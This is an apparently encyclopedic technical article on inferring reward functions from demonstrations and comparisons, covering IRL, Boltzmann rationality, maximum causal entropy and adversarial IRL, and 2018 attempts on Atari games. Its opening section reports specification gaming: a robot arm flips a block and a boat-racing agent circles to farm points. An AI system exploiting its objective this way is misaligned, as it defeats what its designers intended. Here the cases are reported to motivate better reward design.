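# Inferring Reward Functions from Demonstrations and Pairwise Comparisons

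## Why rewards are inferred, and the terms needed to follow how

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm infers a goal from what people do or prefer, instead of being given it as a formula. It belongs to reinforcement learning, where an agent (for example, a program that steers a robot or plays a game) improves by trial and error. A *reward function* assigns a numerical reward to each step the agent takes, and the training algorithm searches for behaviour that earns the most total reward. The reward function encodes the goal, so an error in it leads the agent to learn the wrong behaviour.

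The *intended reward* is the reward function that would express what a person wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. A *learned reward* is one that an algorithm infers from human data, which here means mainly demonstrations and comparisons. A *demonstration* is a record of a person or an expert program showing the desired behaviour. A *comparison* is a judgement of which of two pieces of behaviour is better. Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL).

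### The trouble with writing a reward by hand

Some goals are easy to write down as rewards. In chess, a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss is enough, as Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Cleaning a table or scrambling an egg has no ready-made score, and a designer who invents one can easily leave something out.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. That face is high when the block is stacked correctly, but also when the block is upside down on the table. Flipping the block is much easier than stacking it, and the arm learned to flip it. The paper notes that a fuller reward would also have required the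 red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are obvious in hindsight. The learning algorithm worked correctly, and a weaker one might never have found this solution, so Krakovna and colleagues expect correct specification to matter more as algorithms improve.

Designers usually respond by patching the reward and training again. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this is slow and costly because each round means training an agent to convergence. It also seems to be normal practice. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) collected researchers' accounts of how they designed the rewards in eight publications on self-driving. In all eight cases, they had adjusted weights or terms by trial and error until the trained policy looked satisfactory. This is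 a small sample from one field, but the researchers who collected it suspect that other fields work the same way.

A reward tuned until one agent behaves well in one environment may still fail in the next. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) concludes from this that a written reward is an observation about what the designer wants, and that an algorithm should interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. On that view, the written reward is one piece of evidence among others, and people can supply some of the other evidence more easily than a formula. Someone who would have forgotten the condition about the top face can still look at a flipped block and a stacked block and say which is better.

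Demonstrations can also supply information that a reward function lacks. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on its score in a boat-racing game, where players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Almost any human player would have tried to finish the race, so a few recordings of people playing would have contained the information missing from the score.

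An agent that copies demonstrations directly, without inferring a reward, depends on the quantity and quality of its data and may act irrationally where the data are missing or poor, according to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025). With a reward, the agent can practise in situations that nobody demonstrated, and it can end up better than the demonstrator. Rawat and Rust cite a case in which researchers inferred a route-preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million Google Maps trips, and the recommendations based on it improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent. The benefit depends on the inferred reward being right about situations that were not demonstrated, and the data may not be enough to determine whether it is.

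### Where the subject comes from

In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), Stuart Russell posed the field's founding question: given an agent's behaviour, what reward is it pursuing? Ng and Russell (2000) turned this into a mathematical problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and looked for the reward functions that would make it so. A large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal, so they needed extra heuristics to choose among them. This ambiguity remains a difficulty in the field.

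Economists had been working on much the same problem since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice. They wanted to infer people's preferences from sequences of decisions to predict the effects of, say, a new tax. The two fields developed similar mathematics independently, and Rawat and Rust explain the correspondence in detail.

Russell returned to the problem with two Berkeley colleagues in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018), which they presented at a NeurIPS workshop on deep reinforcement learning. Given a game's score, reinforcement learning already outperformed humans on 70 percent of Atari games, but no IRL algorithm had reached human level on those games without the score. Their attempt to narrow this gap had mixed results. They used only demonstrations, eight per game, which came from a program trained on the true reward,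 not from people. They contrasted their method with earlier work by Christiano and colleagues (2017), who had asked people to pick the better of two trajectories in Atari games.

Gleave and Russell, with changing co-authors, then moved from building reward-learning algorithms to studying which rewards the data can identify and how far a learned reward is from the intended one. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), including Gleave and Russell, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains with unlimited demonstrations or comparisons.

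"Line of work" is only a description of these papers, which share a subject and two authors. Tucker is an author of the first paper only. The idea of combining demonstrations with comparisons came largely from other groups; Skalse and colleagues cite Ibarz and colleagues (2018) and Palan and colleagues (2019), among others.

### Markov decision processes

Nearly all of this research describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). The notation below follows Skalse and colleagues. An MDP consists of

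- a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $\tau(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a distribution $\mu_0$ over starting states;
- a reward function $R(s,a,s')$;
- a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

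A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions $\xi = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$; a finite piece of one is a *fragment*. The *return* of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$G(\xi) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The discount makes later rewards count less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return.

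Chance affects both the policy and the environment, so the useful quantities are averages. The *value* $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The *Q-function* $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_\pi(s')\bigr).$$

The *advantage* of an action in a given state is how much better or worse the action is than what the policy achieves on average from that state: $A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$.

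Averaging the value over starting states gives a single score for the policy, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \mu_0}[V_\pi(s_0)]$. An *optimal policy* $\pi_\star$ maximises this score. Several policies may be optimal, but the optimal functions $Q_\star$, $V_\star$ and $A_\star$ are unique. The optimal advantage is zero for the best action in a state and negative for every worse action.

*Regret* is the return that a policy loses compared with the best available:

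$$\text{Regret}_R(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi') - J_R(\pi).$$

In reward learning, the policy is typically trained on the learned reward, but the subscript $R$ in this formula is the intended reward. A policy can therefore be optimal for the learned reward and still have high regret.

A very small MDP can show many of the difficulties. An agent enters one of three rooms, A, B or C, and the episode ends. The intended reward is 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. An alternative reward function gives 2 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C.

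| | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rival reward | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The single starting state has three actions, and each action leads to its room with certainty. The only reward comes on the first step, so the discount has no effect and the Q-value of entering a room is that room's reward.

### Boltzmann-rational choice

To infer a reward from behaviour, an algorithm must assume something about how the reward produced the behaviour. Ng and Russell assumed that the behaviour was optimal. But people make mistakes, and under that assumption a single mistake can rule out the intended reward. Most later methods assume that people choose better options more often, but not always.

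Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the assumption in a general form. A person picks an option $c$ from a set $C$, and each option corresponds to a trajectory with total reward $r(c)$. The probability of the choice is

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}.$$

A person who chooses this way is *Boltzmann-rational*. The formula covers both kinds of data. In a comparison, $C$ contains the two trajectories being compared. In a demonstration, $C$ contains every trajectory the person could have produced. Nobody lists those alternatives, so the algorithm has to rely on a guess about $C$. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse. Once $C$ is fixed, we can apply Bayes' rule to the formula to infer the reward from the observed choice. The more likely a reward function makes that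 choice, the more credible the function becomes.

The number $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$, every option is equally likely. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability of choosing anything but a best option approaches zero, and each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option is at least as good as all the others. In between, the odds of choosing option $a$ over option $b$ are $\exp(\beta(r(a) - r(b)))$. If $\beta$ times the difference in reward is 1, the odds favor the better option by about 2.7 to 1, and if the product is 3, by about 20 to 1. The predictions depend only on this product, so doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves them unchanged. Many papers, including work by Tucker and colleagues, leave $\beta$ out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

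For single actions, the optimal Q-function replaces the reward of a trajectory, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta Q_\star(s,a))$. Skalse and colleagues use the advantage $A_\star$ instead of $Q_\star$, which gives the same policy because $V_\star(s)$ is the same for every action in a state and cancels out. This policy scores each action as if the agent would behave optimally from the next step on. The *maximal causal entropy* policy has the same exponential form but scores later states by a smoothed maximum, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{a}\exp(\beta Q(s,a))$, instead of the plain maximum used in the ordinary Q-function. The two policies are the same when there is only one decision, as with the three rooms, and can differ when there are several.

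The usual justification for the exponential goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that the relative odds of two options should not depend on which other options are available. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the exponential from a slightly stronger assumption, that the odds of $a$ over $b$ depend only on the difference in their values, through some increasing function $\psi$. With three options, the odds of $a$ over $b$ multiplied by the odds of $b$ over $c$ must equal the odds of $a$ over $c$. So $\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1 + d_2)$ for any two differences, and the only increasing functions with this property are exponentials. The argument needs at least three options. If someone only ever chooses between two, many other functions satisfy this assumption, so pairwise comparisons alone give less reason to require an exponential.

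Economists derive the formula without assuming that people make mistakes. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, a person always takes the best option, but the observer can't see everything that makes it best. If the hidden part follows a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choices look Boltzmann-rational to the observer. The same data can therefore come from a careless person with simple preferences or from a careful person whose preferences the observer sees only in part.

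Luce's condition fails when options resemble each other. Suppose a driver is equally happy to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, so each has probability one half. If we add a second left-hand path almost identical to the first, the formula gives each path one third, and the probability of going left rises to two thirds although the driver's preferences have not changed. *LESS is More* (2020) addresses this "duplicates problem" in robotics, where it is hard to avoid because almost any trajectory has countless near-copies. The formula also leaves out learning. As *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, it describes a failure to optimise a reward, not how someone finds out what the reward is, so it does not fit a beginner who tries things to see what happens unless the model also lets the beginner's estimates improve over time.

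## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

In 2000, Ng and Russell wrote their assumption of optimal behaviour as a set of inequalities on the unknown reward. If $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy and $a_E$ is the action it takes in state $s$, then for every other action $a$

$$Q_{\pi_E}(s,a_E) \ge Q_{\pi_E}(s,a).$$

With the policy fixed, each Q-value is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so the inequalities are linear and a linear program can find rewards that satisfy them. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies them, because every Q-value is then zero and any behavior counts as optimal. To avoid this solution, Ng and Russell added criteria of their own that did not come from the data. They preferred rewards that give the demonstrated action a much higher Q-value than the next-best action, and they penalized large reward values.

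Mistakes cause a second problem. Suppose someone goes through the three-room MDP ten times and enters room A seven times, B twice and C once. If every choice has to be optimal, the three rooms must be equally good, and only constant rewards fit. The three mistaken visits to B and C therefore rule out any reward that makes A better, even though the person chose A seven times.

### Matching feature counts

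Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked for less. They wanted a policy that does as well as the demonstrator under the unknown reward, whether or not anyone can tell what that reward is. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the core of the argument. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a)$. For a car, the features might be its speed, its distance from the car in front and whether it has hit anything. The expected return of a policy is then

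$$J(\pi) = \theta^\top\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Bigr].$$

The expectation on the right is the policy's *feature counts*, and it does not involve $\theta$. Two policies with the same feature counts therefore have the same return under every choice of weights, including the true one. If the feature counts differ by at most $\epsilon$ and the weight vector has length at most 1, the returns differ by at most $\epsilon$.

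Abbeel and Ng's algorithm approaches the demonstrator's feature counts round by round. In each round, it finds the reward weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. When the largest margin is small, some mixture of the collected policies nearly matches the demonstrator's feature counts.

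Matching feature counts produces good behaviour but leaves the reward as uncertain as before. If each room in the three-room example has its own feature, the demonstrated feature counts are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A policy that enters the rooms with those probabilities matches the counts exactly, but it is optimal only if all three rooms give the same reward, so the all-zero reward fits again. Gleave and Toyer note that, in general, many different weights lead to policies with the demonstrator's feature counts, so the method needs another principle to choose among them.

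### A posterior over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, didn't choose. They started from a prior probability for each reward function and updated it with the Boltzmann-rational model of single actions:

$$P(R \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \frac{\exp(\beta Q_\star^R(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta Q_\star^R(s,a'))}.$$

The result is a *posterior distribution*, which describes how plausible each reward function is given the demonstrations. If a demonstrated action would be a mistake under some reward function, that function becomes less likely but isn't ruled out.

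With $\beta = 1$ and equal prior probability on the intended reward (2, 1, 0), the rival (2, 0, 1) and the all-zero reward, the ten visits give posterior odds of about 2.7 to 1 for the intended reward over the rival and about 18 to 1 for the intended reward over the all-zero reward. A hundred visits in the same proportions would raise the odds against the rival to about 22,000 to 1. But the reward (3, 2, 1) predicts the same choices as (2, 1, 0), so the odds between those two stay at their prior value however many visits are observed.

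The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Evaluating a candidate reward requires its optimal Q-function, so the computer has to solve a reinforcement learning problem for every candidate. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer wrote that researchers had made Bayesian IRL work only in relatively simple environments, such as small MDPs with discrete states.

### Maximum causal entropy

Brian Ziebart and colleagues found a cheaper way to break the ties, in work that began in 2008. Among all policies that match the demonstrated feature counts, their method picks the most random one, because any less random policy would build in a preference that the data do not support. The measure of randomness is the *causal entropy*,

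$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Bigr],$$

which adds up how unpredictable the agent's choices are, given the state in which it makes each one.

Causal entropy excludes the randomness of the environment, which Ziebart's first version included because it used the entropy of whole trajectories. In an example from Gleave and Toyer, an agent can take a long, safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a reward of −100 the other half. In the earlier model, a high return can make up for a low probability, so the lucky shortcut is penalized by only $\log 2$, or about 0.69, as though accepting that penalty guaranteed success. With heavy enough discounting, the model predicts that the agent will take the shortcut, although the safe path always has the higher expected return. The two versions agree when the environment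 is deterministic.

To maximise entropy subject to matching the feature counts, we introduce one Lagrange multiplier for each feature. These multipliers turn out to act as the reward weights $\theta$. The solution is the maximal causal entropy policy, which with $\beta = 1$ is

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \exp\bigl(Q_\theta(s,a) - V_\theta(s)\bigr), \qquad V_\theta(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q_\theta(s,a),$$

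$$Q_\theta(s,a) = R_\theta(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s'\mid s,a)\, V_\theta(s').$$

The smoothed maximum makes $V_\theta$ and $Q_\theta$ "soft" versions of the usual functions.

We can reach the same algorithm by maximum likelihood, that is, by looking for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The log-probability of a demonstration, with step $t$ weighted by $\gamma^t$, is $\sum_t \gamma^t \bigl(Q_\theta(s_t,a_t) - V_\theta(s_t)\bigr)$ plus terms for the environment that do not depend on $\theta$. After we substitute the definition of $Q_\theta$, each step contributes, on average,

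$$\gamma^t\bigl(R_\theta(s_t,a_t) + \gamma V_\theta(s_{t+1}) - V_\theta(s_t)\bigr).$$

The $V_\theta(s_{t+1})$ in one step cancels the $-V_\theta(s_{t+1})$ in the next, and only the first value survives:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[V_\theta(s_0)\bigr] + \text{constant}.$$

The first term is the demonstrator's return under the candidate reward, and the second is a smoothed version of the highest return any policy could earn under it. A good candidate makes the gap between them small.

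To improve the fit we need the gradient. The first term is easy, since the gradient of $\theta^\top\phi$ is $\phi$. For the second, the gradient of a log-sum-exp is an average weighted by the softmax probabilities, which here are the policy's own:

$$\nabla V_\theta(s) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\, \nabla Q_\theta(s,a).$$

Since $\nabla Q_\theta(s,a)$ is $\phi(s,a)$ plus the discounted gradient of the next state's value, we can apply the same formula again at each later step. This adds up the features that $\pi_\theta$ expects to meet from $s$ onwards. The gradient is therefore

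$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]}_{\text{demonstrated}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]}_{\text{predicted}}.$$

Fitting raises a feature's weight when the demonstrator encounters that feature more often than the current reward predicts, and lowers it when less often. The fit stops improving when the observed and predicted feature counts are equal, which is Abbeel and Ng's condition.

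In the three-room example, the weights are the rooms' rewards. The table shows one gradient step of size 1, starting from equal rewards.

| | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Predicted from equal rewards | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| First gradient | 0.367 | −0.133 | −0.233 |
| Predicted after one step | 0.464 | 0.281 | 0.255 |
| Second gradient | 0.236 | −0.081 | −0.155 |

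The fit converges when the predictions reach 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Room A's reward is then $\ln 3.5 \approx 1.25$ higher than B's, and B's is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ higher than C's. The gradient entries always sum to zero, so fitting never changes the average reward. Starting from zero gives (1.07, −0.19, −0.88), and starting from 5 for each room makes every number 5 higher. The intended reward has differences of 1 and 1, which predict 6.7, 2.4 and 0.9 visits out of ten. The observed 7, 2 and 1 are the closest whole numbers, so the error in the learned reward comes from having only ten visits.

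If the demonstrator had never entered room C, lowering C's reward would always make the data slightly more probable, so the fit would never converge. In practice, one has to prevent this by capping the weights or penalising large ones.

When the environment is random, the values in the derivation cancel exactly only if the next states in the data match the true transition probabilities, which a finite set of demonstrations won't quite do. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the leftover terms can make the exact likelihood non-convex, so an optimiser may get stuck at a poor solution. The version whose only value term is $V_\theta(s_0)$ stays convex, so it is easier to optimise.

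The likelihood derivation doesn't require the reward to be linear, so we can replace $\theta^\top\phi$ with a neural network and $\phi$ with the network's gradient. This gives up the maximum-entropy justification, although Gleave and Toyer report that it still seems to work well in practice. The "predicted" term is a harder problem because it requires a new soft-optimal policy after every change to the reward. In a small MDP, we can compute that policy from the known transition probabilities, but for a robot we would need a full run of reinforcement learning each time. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) avoids this by improving a policy a little after each reward update and reweighting its trajectories to estimate the predicted term.

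### Adversarial IRL

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the reweighting and trained a classifier. Their method, AIRL, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which a *generator* produces fake samples and a *discriminator* learns to tell them from real ones. In AIRL, the generator is the policy $\pi$, and the real samples are the demonstrator's steps. The discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator, and it has a fixed form,

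$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $f$ is a neural network and the algorithm fills in $\pi(a\mid s)$ from the current policy. The form comes from a standard fact about classifiers. If real and fake samples are equally common, the best possible classifier outputs $p_{\text{real}}/(p_{\text{real}}+p_{\text{fake}})$. The fake probability is already known, so $\exp f$ has to learn the real one.

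Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect its trajectories.
2. Train $f$ by logistic regression, so that $D$ separates the demonstrator's steps from the policy's.
3. Give each step the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log\pi(a\mid s)$.
4. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning method.

The $-\log\pi$ term in step 3, averaged over the policy's own actions, is the policy's entropy, so the policy maximises $f$ plus entropy, as in maximum causal entropy IRL. In the three-room example, if the policy starts uniform and the discriminator is perfect, the rewards in step 3 are 0.74 for A, −0.51 for B and −1.20 for C, and the policy shifts toward A. Once its room probabilities match the demonstrator's, all three rewards are zero and the policy stops changing.

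At that point the discriminator can't tell the two sources apart and outputs ½ everywhere, which requires $\exp f(s,a) = \pi_E(a\mid s)$. A demonstrator who follows the maximal causal entropy policy has $\pi_E = \exp(Q - V)$, so

$$f(s,a) = \log\pi_E(a\mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s) = A(s,a),$$

the (soft) advantage function. For the three rooms, $f$ is $\ln 0.7$, $\ln 0.2$ and $\ln 0.1$, with the same differences as before. An earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), also ends with a discriminator that outputs ½ everywhere, but its discriminator has no separate $f$ inside it, so only the policy is left.

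The argument describes where training ends if it succeeds, which is not guaranteed. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, adds that classifying single steps is a practical substitute for classifying whole trajectories. The theory starts from a whole-trajectory classifier. Its log-odds are a sum with one term per step, and AIRL trains on these terms one at a time. Fu and colleagues tried the whole-trajectory version, and it failed on all but the simplest of their benchmark tasks.

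### Separating the reward from the environment

The advantage function reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour but describes the goal poorly, because it scores each action by how good it was in the training environment. If a wall there made it best to go left, the advantage function will still reward going left after someone moves the wall. The advantage is the reward plus a potential-shaping term, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged in the training environment but may change it elsewhere.

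Fu and colleagues tried to split the two apart by giving $f$ a structure:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Here $g$ is meant to be the reward and can depend only on the state, while the terms with $h$ are meant to absorb the shaping. If the true reward also depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, the advantage is $R(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which has the same form. One solution is therefore $g = R$ and $h = V$. Fu and colleagues prove that, under a further condition on the environment, this is the only solution apart from added constants.

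The condition is that every pair of states must be linked, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly *linked* if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. Gleave and Toyer give a simple example that fails the condition, a grid in which every move goes to a neighbouring cell. If we colour the grid like a chessboard, white cells lead only to black ones and black cells only to white ones, so no white cell is linked to a black one. The algorithm could then raise the reward of all the white cells relative to the black ones and fit the data equally well. Adding a "stay" action fixes this.

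It is unclear how often real tasks meet the condition. Fu and colleagues say that all of their test environments do, but Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard robot simulations or Atari games do. Kang argues that the ambiguity returns unless four requirements all hold: a state-only reward, deterministic dynamics, the linking condition with enough coverage, and exact convergence.

The experiments were more encouraging than this list suggests. Fu and colleagues took their demonstrations from policies trained on the true reward. In random MDPs with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant. When they changed the transition probabilities, a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal, while one trained on an unrestricted $g(s,a)$ did little better than random. In a maze where the wall changed sides between training and testing, only AIRL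 with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently.

The hardest test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. The researchers shrank and disabled two of its legs, then trained a new policy on the learned reward. The ant crawled forward on its hind legs, and the policy scored an average of 130 over five runs, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. The policy that GAIL had learned on the original ant scored −59. The learned reward therefore still worked on the altered ant, unlike the GAIL policy, but it led to less than half the score achieved with the true reward.

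When nothing changed between training and testing, AIRL with an unrestricted reward did about as well as GAIL from 50 demonstrations. In this setting, making the reward depend only on the state cut AIRL's score on Half-Cheetah, a running task, from 1,840 to 892.

Good scores can also come from a flaw in the set-up. Many simulated tasks end the episode when the robot falls, and many IRL programs implicitly assign zero reward to everything after that. If the network can output only positive rewards, staying upright always earns more reward than falling, whatever the network has learned. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding that, in one standard benchmark, a constant positive reward until the episode ends is enough to produce hopping that looks competent. They recommend testing IRL algorithms on episodes of fixed length, where this can't happen. All of these tasks gave the algorithm a compact description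 of the robot's state. Tucker and colleagues tried AIRL on raw game images the following year.

### How many demonstrations are enough

Ten visits to the three rooms are too few for a precise estimate. The logarithm of a ratio of two counts has a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{1/n_1 + 1/n_2}$. The estimated difference between B and C is therefore 0.69 with a standard error of about 1.2, so we can't even conclude that B is better than C. With a hundred times as many visits in the same proportions, the standard error falls by a factor of ten, to 0.12.

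Until recently, theorists could prove only weaker guarantees for problems with many steps. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, earlier bounds on how well the learned reward explains the demonstrator shrank as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrated trajectories, and grew with the square of the trajectory length. Their own bound shrinks as $1/n$, so halving it takes twice as many demonstrations instead of four times as many. In favourable cases, their bound does not depend on the trajectory length.

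The bound covers maximum causal entropy IRL with a reward that is linear in $d$ features. It applies to the squared error in the reward weights and to the *KL divergence* between the demonstrator's trajectories and the learned policy's, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. Both are of order $d/n$ in the simplest case, where the environment is deterministic, $\beta = 1$ and some reward in the class explains the demonstrator exactly. In large samples, the average KL divergence is about $d/2n$. The three rooms have $d = 2$ once we set aside the overall level, so the divergence should be about 0.001 after a thousand visits.

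Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can improve on the $d/n$ rate for the weights in this simplest case by more than logarithmic factors. In random environments, there is still a gap between their method's guarantee and what might be possible. If no reward in the class fits the demonstrator, the bound holds relative to the best reward in the class. They did not run experiments.

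The inferred reward can be inaccurate even when the error in this sense is small, because the bound weights each error by how much it affects behaviour in the demonstrated environment. If some combination of features hardly affected what the demonstrator did, its weight can be far off while the measured error stays small. In such cases, the bound also requires more demonstrations before it applies. An inaccurate weight of this kind is harmless for imitation in the same environment, but those features may matter in a new one.

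The new rate doesn't give IRL an advantage over *behavioural cloning*, which fits a policy directly to the demonstrated actions. Cloning already had a $1/n$ guarantee from Foster and colleagues (2024). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that IRL is the better choice when a few features describe the reward but the resulting policy is complicated, and that cloning is better when the policy is easy to describe.

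Some methods have an error that more data of the usual kind will not remove. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues (2025) consider learning from a fixed log in which each action has only one recorded outcome. A natural approach is to choose $Q$ and $R$ to minimise the squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and $R(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$, where $s'$ is the recorded next state. In a random environment, the average squared difference includes an extra term, $\gamma^2$ times the variance of $V(s')$. Minimising the total can make $V$ flatter than it should be, because a flatter $V$ reduces this term. A longer log doesn't help, since the term stays the same size. Two independent outcomes for the same state and action would solve the problem, but the log has only one, so Kang and colleagues estimate the extra term and subtract it.

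Comparing policies may not require recovering the reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) replaces the reward with $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, the function that AIRL's $f$ converges to. This function differs from the true reward only by shaping, which changes every policy's value by the same amount and so leaves the differences in value between policies unchanged. The paper gives estimates of these differences with error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and valid confidence intervals. This requires a known discount rate, a demonstrator who chooses every action with some minimum probability, and an environment that stays the same.

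## The 2018 attempt to learn rewards for video games

In 2018, Tucker and colleagues adapted AIRL to video games, using only the screen as input. They knew of only one earlier attempt to use IRL on video games. In that work, Eiji Uchibe trained a classifier to recognise the expert's moves and used the classifier as a reward, but the resulting policies rarely beat behavioural cloning.

### Why games were harder than simulated robots

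The standard input for an Atari game is four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Humanoid, one of the more challenging simulated robots, has an input of 376 numbers. With 75 times as many inputs, a discriminator has many more ways to tell the expert's play and the policy's apart using details unrelated to the goal.

Rewards in games also tend to change abruptly. In a shooting game, a shot that touches the target earns points, but one that misses by a pixel earns nothing. Robot tasks usually reward something that varies smoothly, such as forward speed, so a slightly better action earns slightly more.

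Good players may also handle the same situation in different ways. For example, an expert might veer sharply left around an obstacle in some recordings and sharply right in others. A reward network that does not distinguish these cases may give both actions similar rewards. A policy trained on those rewards could alternate between left and right, go almost straight ahead and crash. To prevent this, the network has to learn a sharp boundary between the positions where left is better and those where right is better, and such boundaries are typically harder to represent.

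### A convolutional baseline and three changes

Tucker and colleagues first changed as little of AIRL as they could. They replaced its networks with convolutional ones, which suit images, and let the policy choose from a discrete set of actions, such as button presses. They also switched to PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that does better on Atari than the one in the original AIRL. This baseline, CNN-AIRL, scored some points in a simple game called Catcher but never beat random play on Atari. They then made three more changes.

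One change was to give the discriminator more data. AIRL's discriminator compares the demonstrations with the policy's most recent *rollout*, the stretch of play just recorded. Here a rollout was 1,024 time steps, few enough for the discriminator to memorise. Once it has done so, it gives the policy little information about which actions are better. Tucker and colleagues therefore compared the demonstrations with the last $k$ rollouts, much as guided cost learning had done.

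Another was to normalise the reward. PPO judges an action by comparing the rewards that follow it with a prediction based on past rewards. In AIRL the reward network keeps changing, so these predictions are always somewhat out of date. Tucker and colleagues couldn't stop the reward from changing, but they could hold its scale steady:

$$\tilde f(s,a) = \frac{f(s,a) - m}{\sigma},$$

where $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward on the trajectories last used to train the discriminator. They justified this by noting that shifting a reward and rescaling it by a positive factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged. That is true if every episode has the same length. If a game ends when the player fails, a constant shift can change whether it pays to keep playing, which is the same problem as with the robots that fall over.

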